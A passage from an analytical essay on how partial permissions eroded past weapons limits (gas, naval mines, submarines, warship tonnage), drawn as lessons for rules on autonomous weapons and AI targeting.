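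A rule on weapons would do little to limit the delegation of targeting or nuclear decisions. The Geneva experts' text covers weapon systems that can engage a target. Lavender only supplied names to people who ordered the attacks, so even a complete ban on autonomous attacks against people would not have covered it.

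## What partial permission did to the ban on chemical weapons

Drones and targeting software are too new to show whether accepting a lesser form of a weapon leads states to accept a worse one. Chemical weapons have a much longer record. States first restricted gas in 1899, and since then they have nearly always allowed something close to what they banned. For decades armies could keep gas for retaliation, and police may still use tear gas.

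### The 1899 ban on gas shells

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments considered a ban on gas shells, which no army yet possessed. The text, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covers only "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted it largely because they did not think it mattered much. The American naval delegate objected that gas might prove decisive without causing needless suffering. The United States never joined, and Britain joined only in 1907.

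The wording left several loopholes. A shell that also scattered shrapnel had more than one object, and gas released from a cylinder involved no projectile. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed if a non-party joined either side.

The same conference also banned poison and poisoned weapons without debate, which could be read as closing these gaps. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, argues that diplomats gradually removed industrial gases from the old prohibition on poison by treating them separately. The legal historian Vec found that before 1915 most lawyers took "poison" to mean contaminated wells, food or weapons. In 1918 the French professor Antoine Pillet used the narrower rule to limit the broader one, arguing that the poison ban did not cover gas because gas had its own rule. Governments could later make a similar argument in Geneva,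 claiming that whatever a text on autonomous weapons leaves out must be lawful.

### How armies justified each step from tear gas to mustard gas

Both France and Germany used irritants before they used lethal gas. In 1914, French soldiers reportedly took to the front the kind of tear-gas grenades that Paris police had used against criminals before the war. That October, German gunners at Neuve-Chapelle fired shells containing shrapnel and an irritant powder. The 1899 Hague Declaration banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, and the shrapnel gave these shells a second purpose. The powder was so weak that the French hardly noticed it, which gave German chemists a reason to look for something stronger.

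On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine along a six-kilometre front. Since they had fired no projectile, they could claim to have followed the letter of the declaration. Hansard (1915) records that within a month a British MP named Denman asked in parliament whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the text mentioned only projectiles but said its purpose was obviously to stop the spread of gas by any method.

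Tennant was surely right about the purpose, but it is less clear that the gap in the wording caused the attack. Cylinders also suited an army short of shells, and Vec reports that no document from the time explains the German decision. The justifications came afterwards. Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned the gas attacks, said in the 1920s that the chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, had apparently reviewed the legal question himself and found no violation. Germany also called the attack a reprisal for French gas, an excuse modern historians reject, and argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery.

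Germany's enemies protested little and soon used gas themselves. Sir John French, the British commander, had condemned the attack as barbaric, but according to History News Network he soon changed his position. British troops released chlorine at Loos in September. In December the Germans added phosgene, which is deadlier and harder to notice, and the Allies adopted it too. When the Red Cross appealed to both sides in February 1918 to give up gas, the Allies called their own use a reprisal, and so accepted that the rule existed even though it no longer restrained anyone.

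In July 1917, German guns fired mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs, in ordinary shells. This was close to what the declaration had forbidden. The declaration had arguably lapsed under its own terms by then, because the United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war. The armies had stopped needing a loophole long before that, however. Gaps in the text made the first steps toward gas warfare easier to defend, but the deadlock in the trenches better explains why the armies kept going.

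The ICRC's *Arms control over emerging technologies* (2019) gives an example of how one violation could excuse another. In May 1915, French aircraft bombed factories in Ludwigshafen at some risk to civilians. The French justified the raid by saying that the factories made Germany's gas.

### The Geneva Protocol and the right to retaliate

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts concluded that gas had too many industrial uses to be controlled, and that the only practicable limit was to forbid its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. This would have permitted gas against soldiers. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overruled the subcommittee and obtained a complete ban on use. The treaty never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it.

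Hughes's wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol, which governments signed on 17 June 1925. It prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of similar liquids, materials and devices, as well as bacteriological warfare. The ban no longer depends on whether a projectile delivers the gas or whether spreading gas is the weapon's sole purpose. This is much closer to Schelling's simple focal line of "no gas" than the experts' rule would have been.

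The Geneva Protocol allowed states to make and store gas, and it bound the parties only "as between themselves". Zanders reads it as a contract, so if one party breaks it, the others no longer have to keep it. Many governments made this explicit through reservations. When France ratified the protocol in 1926, it declared that it was bound only towards other parties, and not towards an enemy that broke the rules or whose allies did. Because of such reservations, NTI's *Geneva Protocol* describes the treaty as a no-first-use agreement. The treaty has no system of verification.

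In terms of the repeated game, a great strength of this arrangement is that soldiers usually detect a gas attack, so retaliation can follow quickly. But a country without gas of its own cannot retaliate in kind. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both were parties to the ban. Italian officials said that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

Japan had signed the protocol but not ratified it. It began making gas secretly in 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. It escalated in stages, from tear gas in 1937 to vomiting agents in 1938 and mustard gas in 1939. Yet when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the army's chief of staff forbade them to use gas. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a post on the blog Far Outliers, suggests that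 he feared using it against Western countries that could respond in kind.

### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

Many people expected gas to become a permanent part of warfare (NDU Press, 2020). Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers, but Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use lethal gas against one another on the battlefield. Historians usually give a combination of reasons: each side feared retaliation, armed forces were unprepared for chemical warfare, and governments felt an aversion to gas that public opinion and the protocol reinforced.

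Fear of retaliation explains Japan's behaviour well, since its army used gas against Chinese troops but avoided it against opponents with large stocks. In 1942 President Roosevelt threatened Japan with "retaliation in kind and in full measure" if it kept using gas in China (US Army, *Chemical Warfare Bulletin*, 1942). He did not carry out the threat, although Japan had already used gas there for years. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy, and that the policy reflected the alliance behind it.

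Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald accept that deterrence mattered, but think it does not explain why governments refrained from using gas when they also had good reason to fear incendiary raids and submarine attacks on merchant ships, and both sides used those. Gas was less destructive than firebombing and easier to defend against. They conclude that political opposition had already set gas apart from other weapons, so using it first would cross a recognised threshold. They think this taboo also explains much of the unpreparedness for gas warfare, because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

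They add that fear of retaliation cannot explain why the Americans did not gas Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands. Gas would have been very effective there, and Japan, they say, could not have retaliated. That claim is a little too strong, since Japan could still have used more gas against America's Chinese ally. But the example suggests that something besides fear for its own troops held the United States back.

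The taboo was too weak to protect China or Ethiopia. Deterrence seems to best explain who was spared, while the taboo helps explain why gas in particular became the threshold. It is harder to say why armies were unprepared to use gas. Price and Tannenwald attribute this to the norm, whereas the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared gas with submarines and bombing, emphasises the internal culture of armed forces. If Price and Tannenwald are right, Hughes's decision in Washington had a large effect, because armies allowed to gas soldiers would have trained to do so, and gas might have been as ordinary as artillery by 1939.

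Price and Tannenwald also measure the taboo's strength by the excuses violators offer. In 1915 Germany argued openly that gas was no worse than shells. In the American debate on ratifying the protocol, Senator David Reed called it kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to bayonet him. Both disputed the norm's validity. By the 1980s nobody found it useful to claim that gas was humane. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran but admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and even then it endorsed the general prohibition and pleaded self-defence.

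### Tear gas in Vietnam and the 1993 convention

Governments still disagreed about whether the protocol's "other gases" included tear gas. The United States, which had not yet joined the protocol, used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam. When this became public in 1965, officials defended it as a way to spare civilians mixed in with enemy fighters. Troops were soon using CS, a powerful tear gas, to drive enemy soldiers out of bunkers and tunnels and kill them with guns and bombs. From 1962 to 1971, American aircraft also sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide on forests and crops.

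The use of irritant gas therefore spread well beyond its original justification, much as Bode would predict. But the United States did not use its mustard gas or nerve agents, even though North Vietnam could not have retaliated in kind. Price and Tannenwald list Vietnam with Korea, Algeria and other wars in which armies refrained from chemical warfare without facing a threat of such retaliation. The Algerian example has since become doubtful, because the French historian Christophe Lafaye has documented French troops using irritants in caves, where a supposedly non-lethal gas can kill.

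American practice then became stricter. In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted by 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, that the protocol covered all chemical agents in war. The United States voted against, but in April 1975 President Ford signed Executive Order 11850, which renounced the first use of herbicides in war except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. It also renounced the first use of tear gas except in defensive situations to save lives, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew. Any such use required the president's approval in advance. Two days later the United States joined the protocol, reserving the right to retaliate with chemical weapons, as FAS's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating* shows.

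The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further, banning the development, production and possession of chemical weapons as well as their use. Its parties commit themselves "never under any circumstances" to break it. Zanders contrasts this with the protocol, which was a contract between states, because an enemy's violation no longer releases a party from the ban. Most states that had reservations to the protocol have withdrawn them. Governments thus accepted stockpiles for almost seventy years without coming to regard first use as normal, and then agreed to give up the stockpiles too.

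The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because the same substance may have peaceful uses. Police may use riot-control agents, which are chemicals such as CS whose irritating effects soon wear off. Armies may not use them "as a method of warfare", a phrase the convention does not define. When the US Senate approved the convention in 1997, it insisted that the president keep the exceptions in Ford's order. Other governments may think some of these exceptions go too far, but this is a dispute about how to apply the convention, and it does not affect the ban on gas as an ordinary weapon.

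### Findings from Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) called it the first major deadly chemical attack in armed conflict in about 25 years. UN inspectors confirmed the sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and gave up the weapons it declared. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and many governments reacted with outrage.

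He was right about the denials but overestimated their effect. Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, later attributed several further attacks to Syrian government forces. In 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Syria could legally keep chlorine to purify water, so joining the convention did not take it away from its forces. The investigators continued to work on older cases, and Ukraine (2026) welcomed their fifth report, on an attack at Kafr Zeita, in a statement to the OPCW's executive council.

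In Ukraine, the best-documented agent is tear gas. Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches and dugouts to force soldiers into the open, where other drones and artillery can hit them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*. American troops used the tear gas CS in much the same way in Vietnam. After a first visit, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found CS in a grenade and in soil from a trench. The OPCW (2025) confirmed CS again in February, and a third OPCW (2025) report in June described traces on the frame of a crashed drone.

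None of these visits was meant to establish who had used the grenades, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Ukraine investigated that question with OPCW help and published a report on 17 November 2026, concluding that a Russian drone had dropped CS on Ukrainian troops in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Ukraine also claims about 14,000 similar incidents, 3,000 of which led to medical treatment, but outside laboratories have tested very few of them. Eight days after the report, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot*. Russia denies using illegal munitions.

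The evidence is weaker for chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that farmers now use to fumigate soil. The US State Department accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence agencies did the same in July 2025. Russia accuses Ukraine in turn. *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026), a report by the state news agency RIA Novosti, gives 6 January and 17 April 2026 as dates on which Ukrainian forces allegedly fired it in the Donetsk region. The OPCW's three visits confirmed only CS, so outsiders have to judge the claims about chloropicrin largely by how much they trust the government making them.

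### When a permitted gas led to a worse one

Armies went from irritants to lethal gas in Europe in 1914–15 and in China in the late 1930s. Iraq reportedly did the same, using tear gas against Iranian troops in 1982 and mustard gas the following year. Each time, commanders wanted to break a deadlock or stop an attack, and the enemy could not immediately respond in kind. These conditions would also have tempted an army that had never used irritants, so the sequence alone does not prove that using irritants led to using lethal gas.

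Police use of tear gas has had no comparable effect. Nearly every country has used it, many for generations, and very few have gone on to gas enemy soldiers. Dispersing a crowd differs from clearing a trench in both place and purpose, and most people can see the difference. Allowing police use does have a drawback, because it keeps the grenades in production and within an army's reach. Vietnam is the main exception to the pattern of battlefield irritants leading to lethal gas, since the United States used irritants there for years without moving on to lethal agents. Doing so would have meant breaking a much older and better-known prohibition than the one Germany faced in 1915.

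Battlefield tear gas is also dangerous because soldiers cannot always identify it, and an army that mistakes it for a deadlier agent may retaliate with one. In one month of autumn 2024, the Ukrainian military could not identify the gas in 308 of the 323 attacks it recorded, because it lacked detectors.

If autonomous weapons follow this pattern, terminal guidance may be the permission most likely to lead to wider autonomy, even though a ship's gun that fires at missiles without human approval looks more alarming. The gun resembles police tear gas, because its setting and targets are far removed from those of a drone hunting infantry. Terminal guidance is more like tear gas in the trenches, because the drone flies over the same battlefield, against the same enemy, as one that would choose its own targets.

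The comparison with chemical weapons makes a rule on autonomy look easier to keep than it would be, in at least two ways. Gas masks and protective clothing reduced the value of gas, and armies could usually win without it, whereas terminal guidance may multiply a drone's success rate several times. Chemical agents also leave evidence that inspectors can collect. They can take soil samples, document who has handled each one and send it to two laboratories, and CS will still be in the soil weeks later. A destroyed tank doesn't show whether a person or software chose it as the target. Even with samples, Ukraine needed more than two years to attribute a single tear-gas grenade to Russia, and its investigators relied partly on a video that a pro-Russian channel had posted online.

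## What happened to limits on naval mines, submarines and warships

Armies could usually win without gas, which made the ban easier to keep. Navies found mines and submarines much harder to give up, so governments accepted both weapons and tried to limit how navies used them. Between 1922 and 1936, governments also limited how many large warships each navy could own.

### The one-hour rule for drifting mines

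The contact mine, which explodes when any hull touches it, is about the simplest weapon that attacks without a further human decision. Russia and Japan laid thousands in their war of 1904–05. The mines did considerable damage to commercial shipping during the war and afterwards, according to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop for legal experts. The dominant naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines, but emerging naval powers opposed it because mines gave them a cheap way to slow a pursuer or blockade a port.

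Hague Convention VIII of 1907 was a compromise. In the preamble, which the U.S. State Department reproduces, the governments conceded that it was "impossible to forbid" automatic contact mines and said they would restrict them instead. They could not require a person to approve each attack, because mines are designed to work with nobody present, so they regulated how long a mine could stay dangerous and where navies could lay it.

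An unanchored mine had to become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid it ceased to control it. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo once it had missed its target. According to Chatham House, the one-hour limit was meant to let a fleeing warship drop mines behind it and get away, while keeping merchant ships that came later safe.

A time limit also limits the area at risk. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour. If nobody knows the current's direction, the mine could be anywhere in a circle of about 43 square kilometres. After a day, the circle would cover almost 25,000 square kilometres. The rule kept the danger fairly close to waters the crew could see when they laid the mine. Ireland made much the same point in Geneva about drones that search for a long time.

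Compliance depends on the mine's design, which could include, for instance, a plug that dissolves in seawater and lets the mine flood and sink. If a live mine is still drifting days after anyone could have laid it, somebody has probably broken the rule, but it may be impossible to tell who. *International Law on Naval Mines* (Plotnikov, 2025) describes this problem in the Black Sea, where mines have gone adrift since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine says that Russia seized some of its mines in Crimea in 2014, so Russia may have laid even a mine that came from Ukrainian stocks.

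The other clauses were looser. Navies could not mine an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, but an admiral could say he also hoped to hit a warship. The 1899 declaration on gas shells used the same phrase and had the same weakness. Navies had to warn shipping of unwatched minefields only "as soon as military exigencies permit". States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline. That clause was still better than the Geneva talks' treatment of existing autonomous weapons, because it required governments to bring old mines up to the new standard.

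### Why the convention did not apply in the world wars

Article 7 made the convention binding only between its parties, and only if every state fighting in the war was a party. If nine of ten belligerents had ratified it, those nine were not bound by it, even in their conduct towards one another. The clause spared governments from obeying rules that an enemy could ignore, but it also meant that one minor belligerent that had not ratified the convention could release all the others from it.

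The convention did not formally apply in the First World War because Russia never joined. Bulgaria's entry into the war in 1915 would also have stopped it from applying, since Bulgaria had signed but not ratified it, according to Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's treaty record. The parties had promised to reopen the question of mines six months before the end of a seven-year term, unless another peace conference settled it first. The term began in January 1910, so the discussion was due in July 1916, while the war was still going on.

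Navies mined the open sea on a larger scale than the diplomats of 1907 had expected. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to trap German submarines. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which explode when a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around them. The 1907 convention mentions only contact mines. In 1945 American aircraft dropped about 12,000 mines around Japan in an operation called Starvation, a name that suggests commercial shipping was a target.

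Levie (1972) writes in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the two world wars amply demonstrated how inadequate the 1907 controls were. They were clearly inadequate as protection for merchant ships. Navies gave up less under the one-hour rule on drifting mines than under the clause on commerce, because a drifting mine can just as easily hit the fleet that laid it.

Lawyers still disagree about the convention's legal force. The Chatham House workshop's summary treats it as customary law, binding on all states. Plotnikov is more doubtful, because he counts only 28 ratifications, with Russia, Spain and Portugal missing, and finds that those who call the convention customary never deal with Article 7. When the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn ships of a minefield in the Corfu Channel, it relied on general principles, including humanity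 and freedom of navigation, instead of the convention. Plotnikov concludes that the principles behind the convention bind all states, even if the convention itself may not. The distinction makes little difference to the duty to warn ships, but it could matter for the one-hour limit, which cannot be derived from a general duty of precaution.

Military manuals have broadened the rules. Plotnikov found that several, including those of Britain, New Zealand and Norway, apply them to all naval mines, and found no state that disputes this. If Bode's account covered every weapon, we would expect decades of mine warfare to have narrowed the rules. However, manuals are only evidence of what governments say they will do.

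Better sensors have prompted an argument for relaxing these limits. Modern mines can recognise a ship by its sound, its magnetic field or the pressure it creates. According to Chatham House, a mine that can tell targets apart need not become inactive when it breaks loose, provided its users program it to attack only lawful targets. An army could similarly argue that a drone that reliably recognises tanks need not stop searching after half an hour. In both cases, the decision should depend on how often the sensor is wrong and how much the surroundings can change while the weapon waits for a target.

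Of the convention's rules, the time limit would transfer best to autonomous weapons, because it is a specific number that engineers can build into the hardware. The duty to clear mines after a war may transfer too. Plotnikov imagines an AI drone that waits off an enemy's coast for a warship of a certain type. He thinks that if the war ends before one arrives, the state that put the drone there should have to remove it, by analogy with the convention.

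### The London rules on submarines

A surface warship traditionally had to stop a merchant ship, search it and, if possible, capture it. The warship could sink the merchant ship only in special circumstances and after taking everyone on board to safety. Britain wanted to abolish submarines but could not persuade the other naval powers. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 therefore accepted submarines and required them to follow the same rules as surface warships.

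Under Article 22 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Most of the treaty expired at the end of 1936, but that November the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan reaffirmed the article in a protocol with no time limit. Germany was the first country outside this group to accept it.

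These rules took away most of what made a submarine useful. It had to surface, where a single shell could sink it, and give up the surprise it depended on. It had no room to take a freighter's crew aboard, so in mid-ocean it usually had to let the ship go.

Otto Kranzbühler, who defended Admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, illustrated the problem with a fast 20,000-ton ship. Fenrick quotes his argument in *Comments on Sally V. and W. Thomas Mallison's Paper*. If a slow trawler with two guns escorted the ship, a submarine could sink the ship without warning, because lawyers treated sailing under escort as resistance. If the navy put those guns on the ship instead, the prosecution's reading required the submarine to surface and order it to stop, even though the armed ship was more dangerous.

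Britain could accept the London rules because its surface fleet could cut off German trade without submarines. Germany had no such fleet. Fenrick, a specialist in the law of war, argues that such a rule needs "a crude reciprocity and rough equivalence of benefits" and that this one had neither. The repeated game in the sceptics' argument assumes that both sides do better when both comply (R) than when both cheat (P). If Germany instead expected a payoff of 1 from a war in which everyone followed the rules and 2 from one in which nobody did, it would break them even if it was certain to be caught. Retaliation in kind was also a weak threat, because the British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans.

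### How Germany loosened its orders

Germany began the war with orders that followed the rules. Its prize ordinance, the code for stopping and seizing merchant ships, included the London requirements to summon a ship and protect the people on board, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. On the first day of the war with Britain, a German submarine violated its orders by sinking the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. Germany denied responsibility.

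The orders then changed step by step. In late September 1939, German submarines received permission to fire on ships that used their radios after being told to stop, and in early October to attack darkened ships near Britain. On 17 October, six weeks into the war, the naval command ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships, although it spared passenger liners for a few more weeks. By August 1940, Germany had declared a zone around Britain in which its submarines would sink even neutral ships on sight.

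Each step had a justification. British merchant ships carried guns, and the Admiralty had ordered them to ram submarines if they could and to report them by radio, which could bring an aircraft within minutes. Kranzbühler argued that a ship doing these things was part of the navy's war effort and not a merchant ship. His argument had some merit, but Britain had armed its ships because it expected submarines to attack them, and each side's precautions gave the other a better excuse to escalate.

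Germany disputed the meaning of "merchant ship" and "active resistance", which the London rules left undefined, rather than openly rejecting the rules. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann found that norms usually survive disputes over how they apply, but these disputes left almost no ships under the rules' protection. The terms "human control" and "specific group of targets" are at least as easy to stretch.

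### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States had insisted for generations that warships should leave merchant vessels alone, and German submarine attacks had helped bring it into the First World War. It abandoned the rule within hours of Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association that supports the submarine force, Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted warfare without consulting anyone, two hours after the first strike. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan* records that Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, issued the order "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" at 5:52 p.m. Washington time.

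Officially this was a reprisal, but the navy had been planning it. Hyman Rickover, who later built up America's nuclear submarine fleet, had already argued in print that submarines could not follow the rules for surface ships and that navies would drop those rules whatever the treaties required. In March 1941 Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted warfare against Japan. The navy's General Board rejected the idea, but Stark kept the report.

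Fenrick cites a historian, Talbott, who thinks the important decision came even earlier, when the US Navy chose to build long-range submarines and plan for economic warfare. Once the navy had a weapon that could cut off an island nation's trade, it was likely to use it. This makes the American case strong evidence for the sceptics, since American officials had drafted rules, issued them to every submarine and probably meant them in peacetime.

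Some restraint survived. Until the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan in 1945, Soviet merchant ships crossed the American war zone to and from their Pacific ports. American submarines generally left them alone but sank a few by mistake, so Fenrick slightly overstates the restraint when he says the submarines did not molest them. But the United States had good reason to spare an ally's cargo ships and lost very little by doing so.

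### What the Dönitz judgment decided

The victors tried Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and later its navy. The charges against him included "waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the Naval Protocol of 1936", as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service*. The tribunal found him not guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships. Fenrick thinks that in context this cleared him over attacks on all enemy merchant ships, because both sides had drawn such ships into the war effort.

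The tribunal found that Dönitz had broken the London protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in the declared zones, but it did not punish him for this because the Allies had done similar things. From April 1940, British submarines off Jutland had orders to attack German ships by day and any ship by night. Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed in writing that the Americans waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from their first day at war. Dönitz went to prison for ten years on other grounds. The protocol remained law, but commanders had little reason to expect punishment for breaking it.

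Kranzbühler's defence of the zones is an example, otherwise missing from Bode's account, of someone citing an accepted weapon to justify a new practice. Navies had already closed large areas of sea with minefields that would destroy any ship that ignored the warnings. He asked why, if that was lawful, a submarine could not do the same in a declared area. He added that methods introduced as reprisals gradually become normal, until nobody calls them reprisals. A defence lawyer was bound to look for such arguments afterwards, and the tribunal rejected this one, but it sounded plausible enough to use in court. Fenrick notes that states have declared such zones in several later wars.

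The law has recovered little since. The US Navy's handbook, as quoted by the Naval Submarine League, calls the rules on submarine attacks against enemy merchant shipping "one of the least developed areas" of the law of war. Fenrick would keep the protocol for ships engaged in ordinary trade, which are common in limited wars, but would treat ships under a warring country's control as part of that country's navy.

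Under heavy jamming, a requirement for human approval of every attack looks uncomfortably like the London rules. A drone that must turn back whenever it loses its link loses the advantage its owner bought it for, as does a submarine that must surface. Both requirements also favour the side with better alternatives, which for drones might be the side with more artillery, pilots or fibre-optic cable.

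The ban on attacking shipwrecked survivors fared better. Crews on several sides broke it, and the US Navy decorated one submarine captain after he reported such an incident. But Fenrick notes that nobody has suggested making these attacks legal. Killing survivors gains a navy little, so governments had no reason to abolish the rule. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous attacks against people falls between these cases. Armed forces would give up more by obeying it than by sparing the shipwrecked, but they could still use drones to hunt vehicles, radars and ships.

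### The tonnage limits of 1922 to 1936

The 1930 treaty that contained the submarine rules also limited how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines the largest navies could own. Navies mostly observed these limits while they lasted. The limits extended a system that Charles Evans Hughes began in Washington in 1921, when he proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap about 1.9 million tons of battleships, including many still under construction.

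| State | Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 (tons) | Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | Heavy cruisers, 1930 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit agreed |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | No limit agreed |

The battleship figures were in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.67 each for France and Italy. No battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

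Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, not 60. Its planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defender. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would have been 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60 per cent it was 1.67 times. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting that figure, the United States and Britain agreed not to fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made an attack on Japan harder.

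This bargain met Fenrick's test of reciprocity better than the submarine rules did. Each of the three main navies gave up ships, saved a lot of money and could see that the others had done the same. Battleships take years to build, in yards that foreign attachés can watch, which is why Coe and Vaynman regard warships as unusually easy to limit.

Navies began to compete in the types of ship whose totals the Washington treaty did not limit. The treaty restricted each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no total for cruisers, so the maximum quickly became the standard. Navies that might have been content with smaller cruisers built up to the limit because their rivals did. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser limits, mainly because Britain wanted many smaller cruisers to guard its trade and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. The London treaty set totals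 in 1930, eight years after the Washington treaty, but France and Italy did not accept them.

The treaty also helped shift effort into aircraft carriers. It let the United States and Japan each convert two unfinished capital ships that they would otherwise have had to scrap. Two carriers built from such hulls, the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. A limit on autonomous weapons could similarly push money towards decision-support systems, which the Geneva text leaves out.

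Japan and Italy cheated by building several cruisers that exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by a thousand tons or more, an excess that foreign observers could not measure from the quayside. Outsiders could count ships much better than they could check what was inside them. Limits on autonomy are even harder to verify, because the forbidden part may be a software setting in a permitted drone.

Japan openly withdrew from the naval limits. The 1930 treaty allowed it almost 70 per cent of the combined American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, and many naval officers regarded this as a humiliation. That November a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had forced the treaty through, and Hamaguchi later died of his wounds. Japan then demanded equality, and when the other powers refused, it gave the required two years' notice in December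 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France agreed new limits that year on the size of ships but not on their number. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

The limits held down battleship building for almost fifteen years, a respectable result for any arms-control treaty. They ended because Japan no longer accepted a ratio it regarded as unequal, and other governments could do little to make it comply. But those governments had two years of warning, and then several more before Japan's battleship *Yamato* was ready. If a state withdrew from a limit on drone software, its rivals might have only the few days it takes to install an update.

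### Legro's explanation from military culture

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, examined why some limits on the use of weapons held in the Second World War while others failed, by comparing submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. He judged how robust each rule was before the war by how precisely governments had defined it, how long it had lasted and withstood violations, and how widely they accepted it.

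Robust rules were not enough to ensure restraint. The submarine rules were precise and Germany had volunteered to accept them, yet they broke down within weeks of the start of the war. The rule against bombing civilians was much vaguer, since a commission of jurists had drafted rules for air warfare in 1923 but no government had adopted them as a treaty. Even so, Germany and Britain both refrained from deliberately attacking each other's cities for the first months of the war.

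Legro's explanation is each armed service's culture, meaning its shared beliefs about how to fight and win. Services prepare for the kind of war they believe in, then notice evidence that favours it and press political leaders to allow it. Dönitz had built his force around sinking merchant ships, so his officers treated the London rules as an obstacle from the start. British admirals saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet and felt less need to attack merchant ships without warning. British air commanders believed in long-range bombing and soon wanted to begin it, whereas the German air force had trained more for supporting the army. Almost no service had made gas central to its plans, which helps explain why it stayed unused.

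Japan fits this explanation well. It had excellent submarines and an enemy with long supply lines across the Pacific, but its navy believed a battle between fleets would decide the war and sent most of its submarines after warships. The United States fits less well. Its submariners had also trained mainly to support the battle fleet, and many captains had to learn to hunt merchant ships after the war began, but its admirals ordered unrestricted warfare on the first day. Japan's dependence on imported oil and food seems to explain that order better than American naval culture does.

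Circumstances may explain the German case too. Germany had a small surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imports, so it was always likely to train its submarines to sink merchant ships. Legro can fairly reply that Japan's circumstances also favoured attacks on shipping, yet its navy largely neglected them. But with so few countries and only three kinds of weapon to compare, one or two cases that don't fit an explanation matter a great deal.

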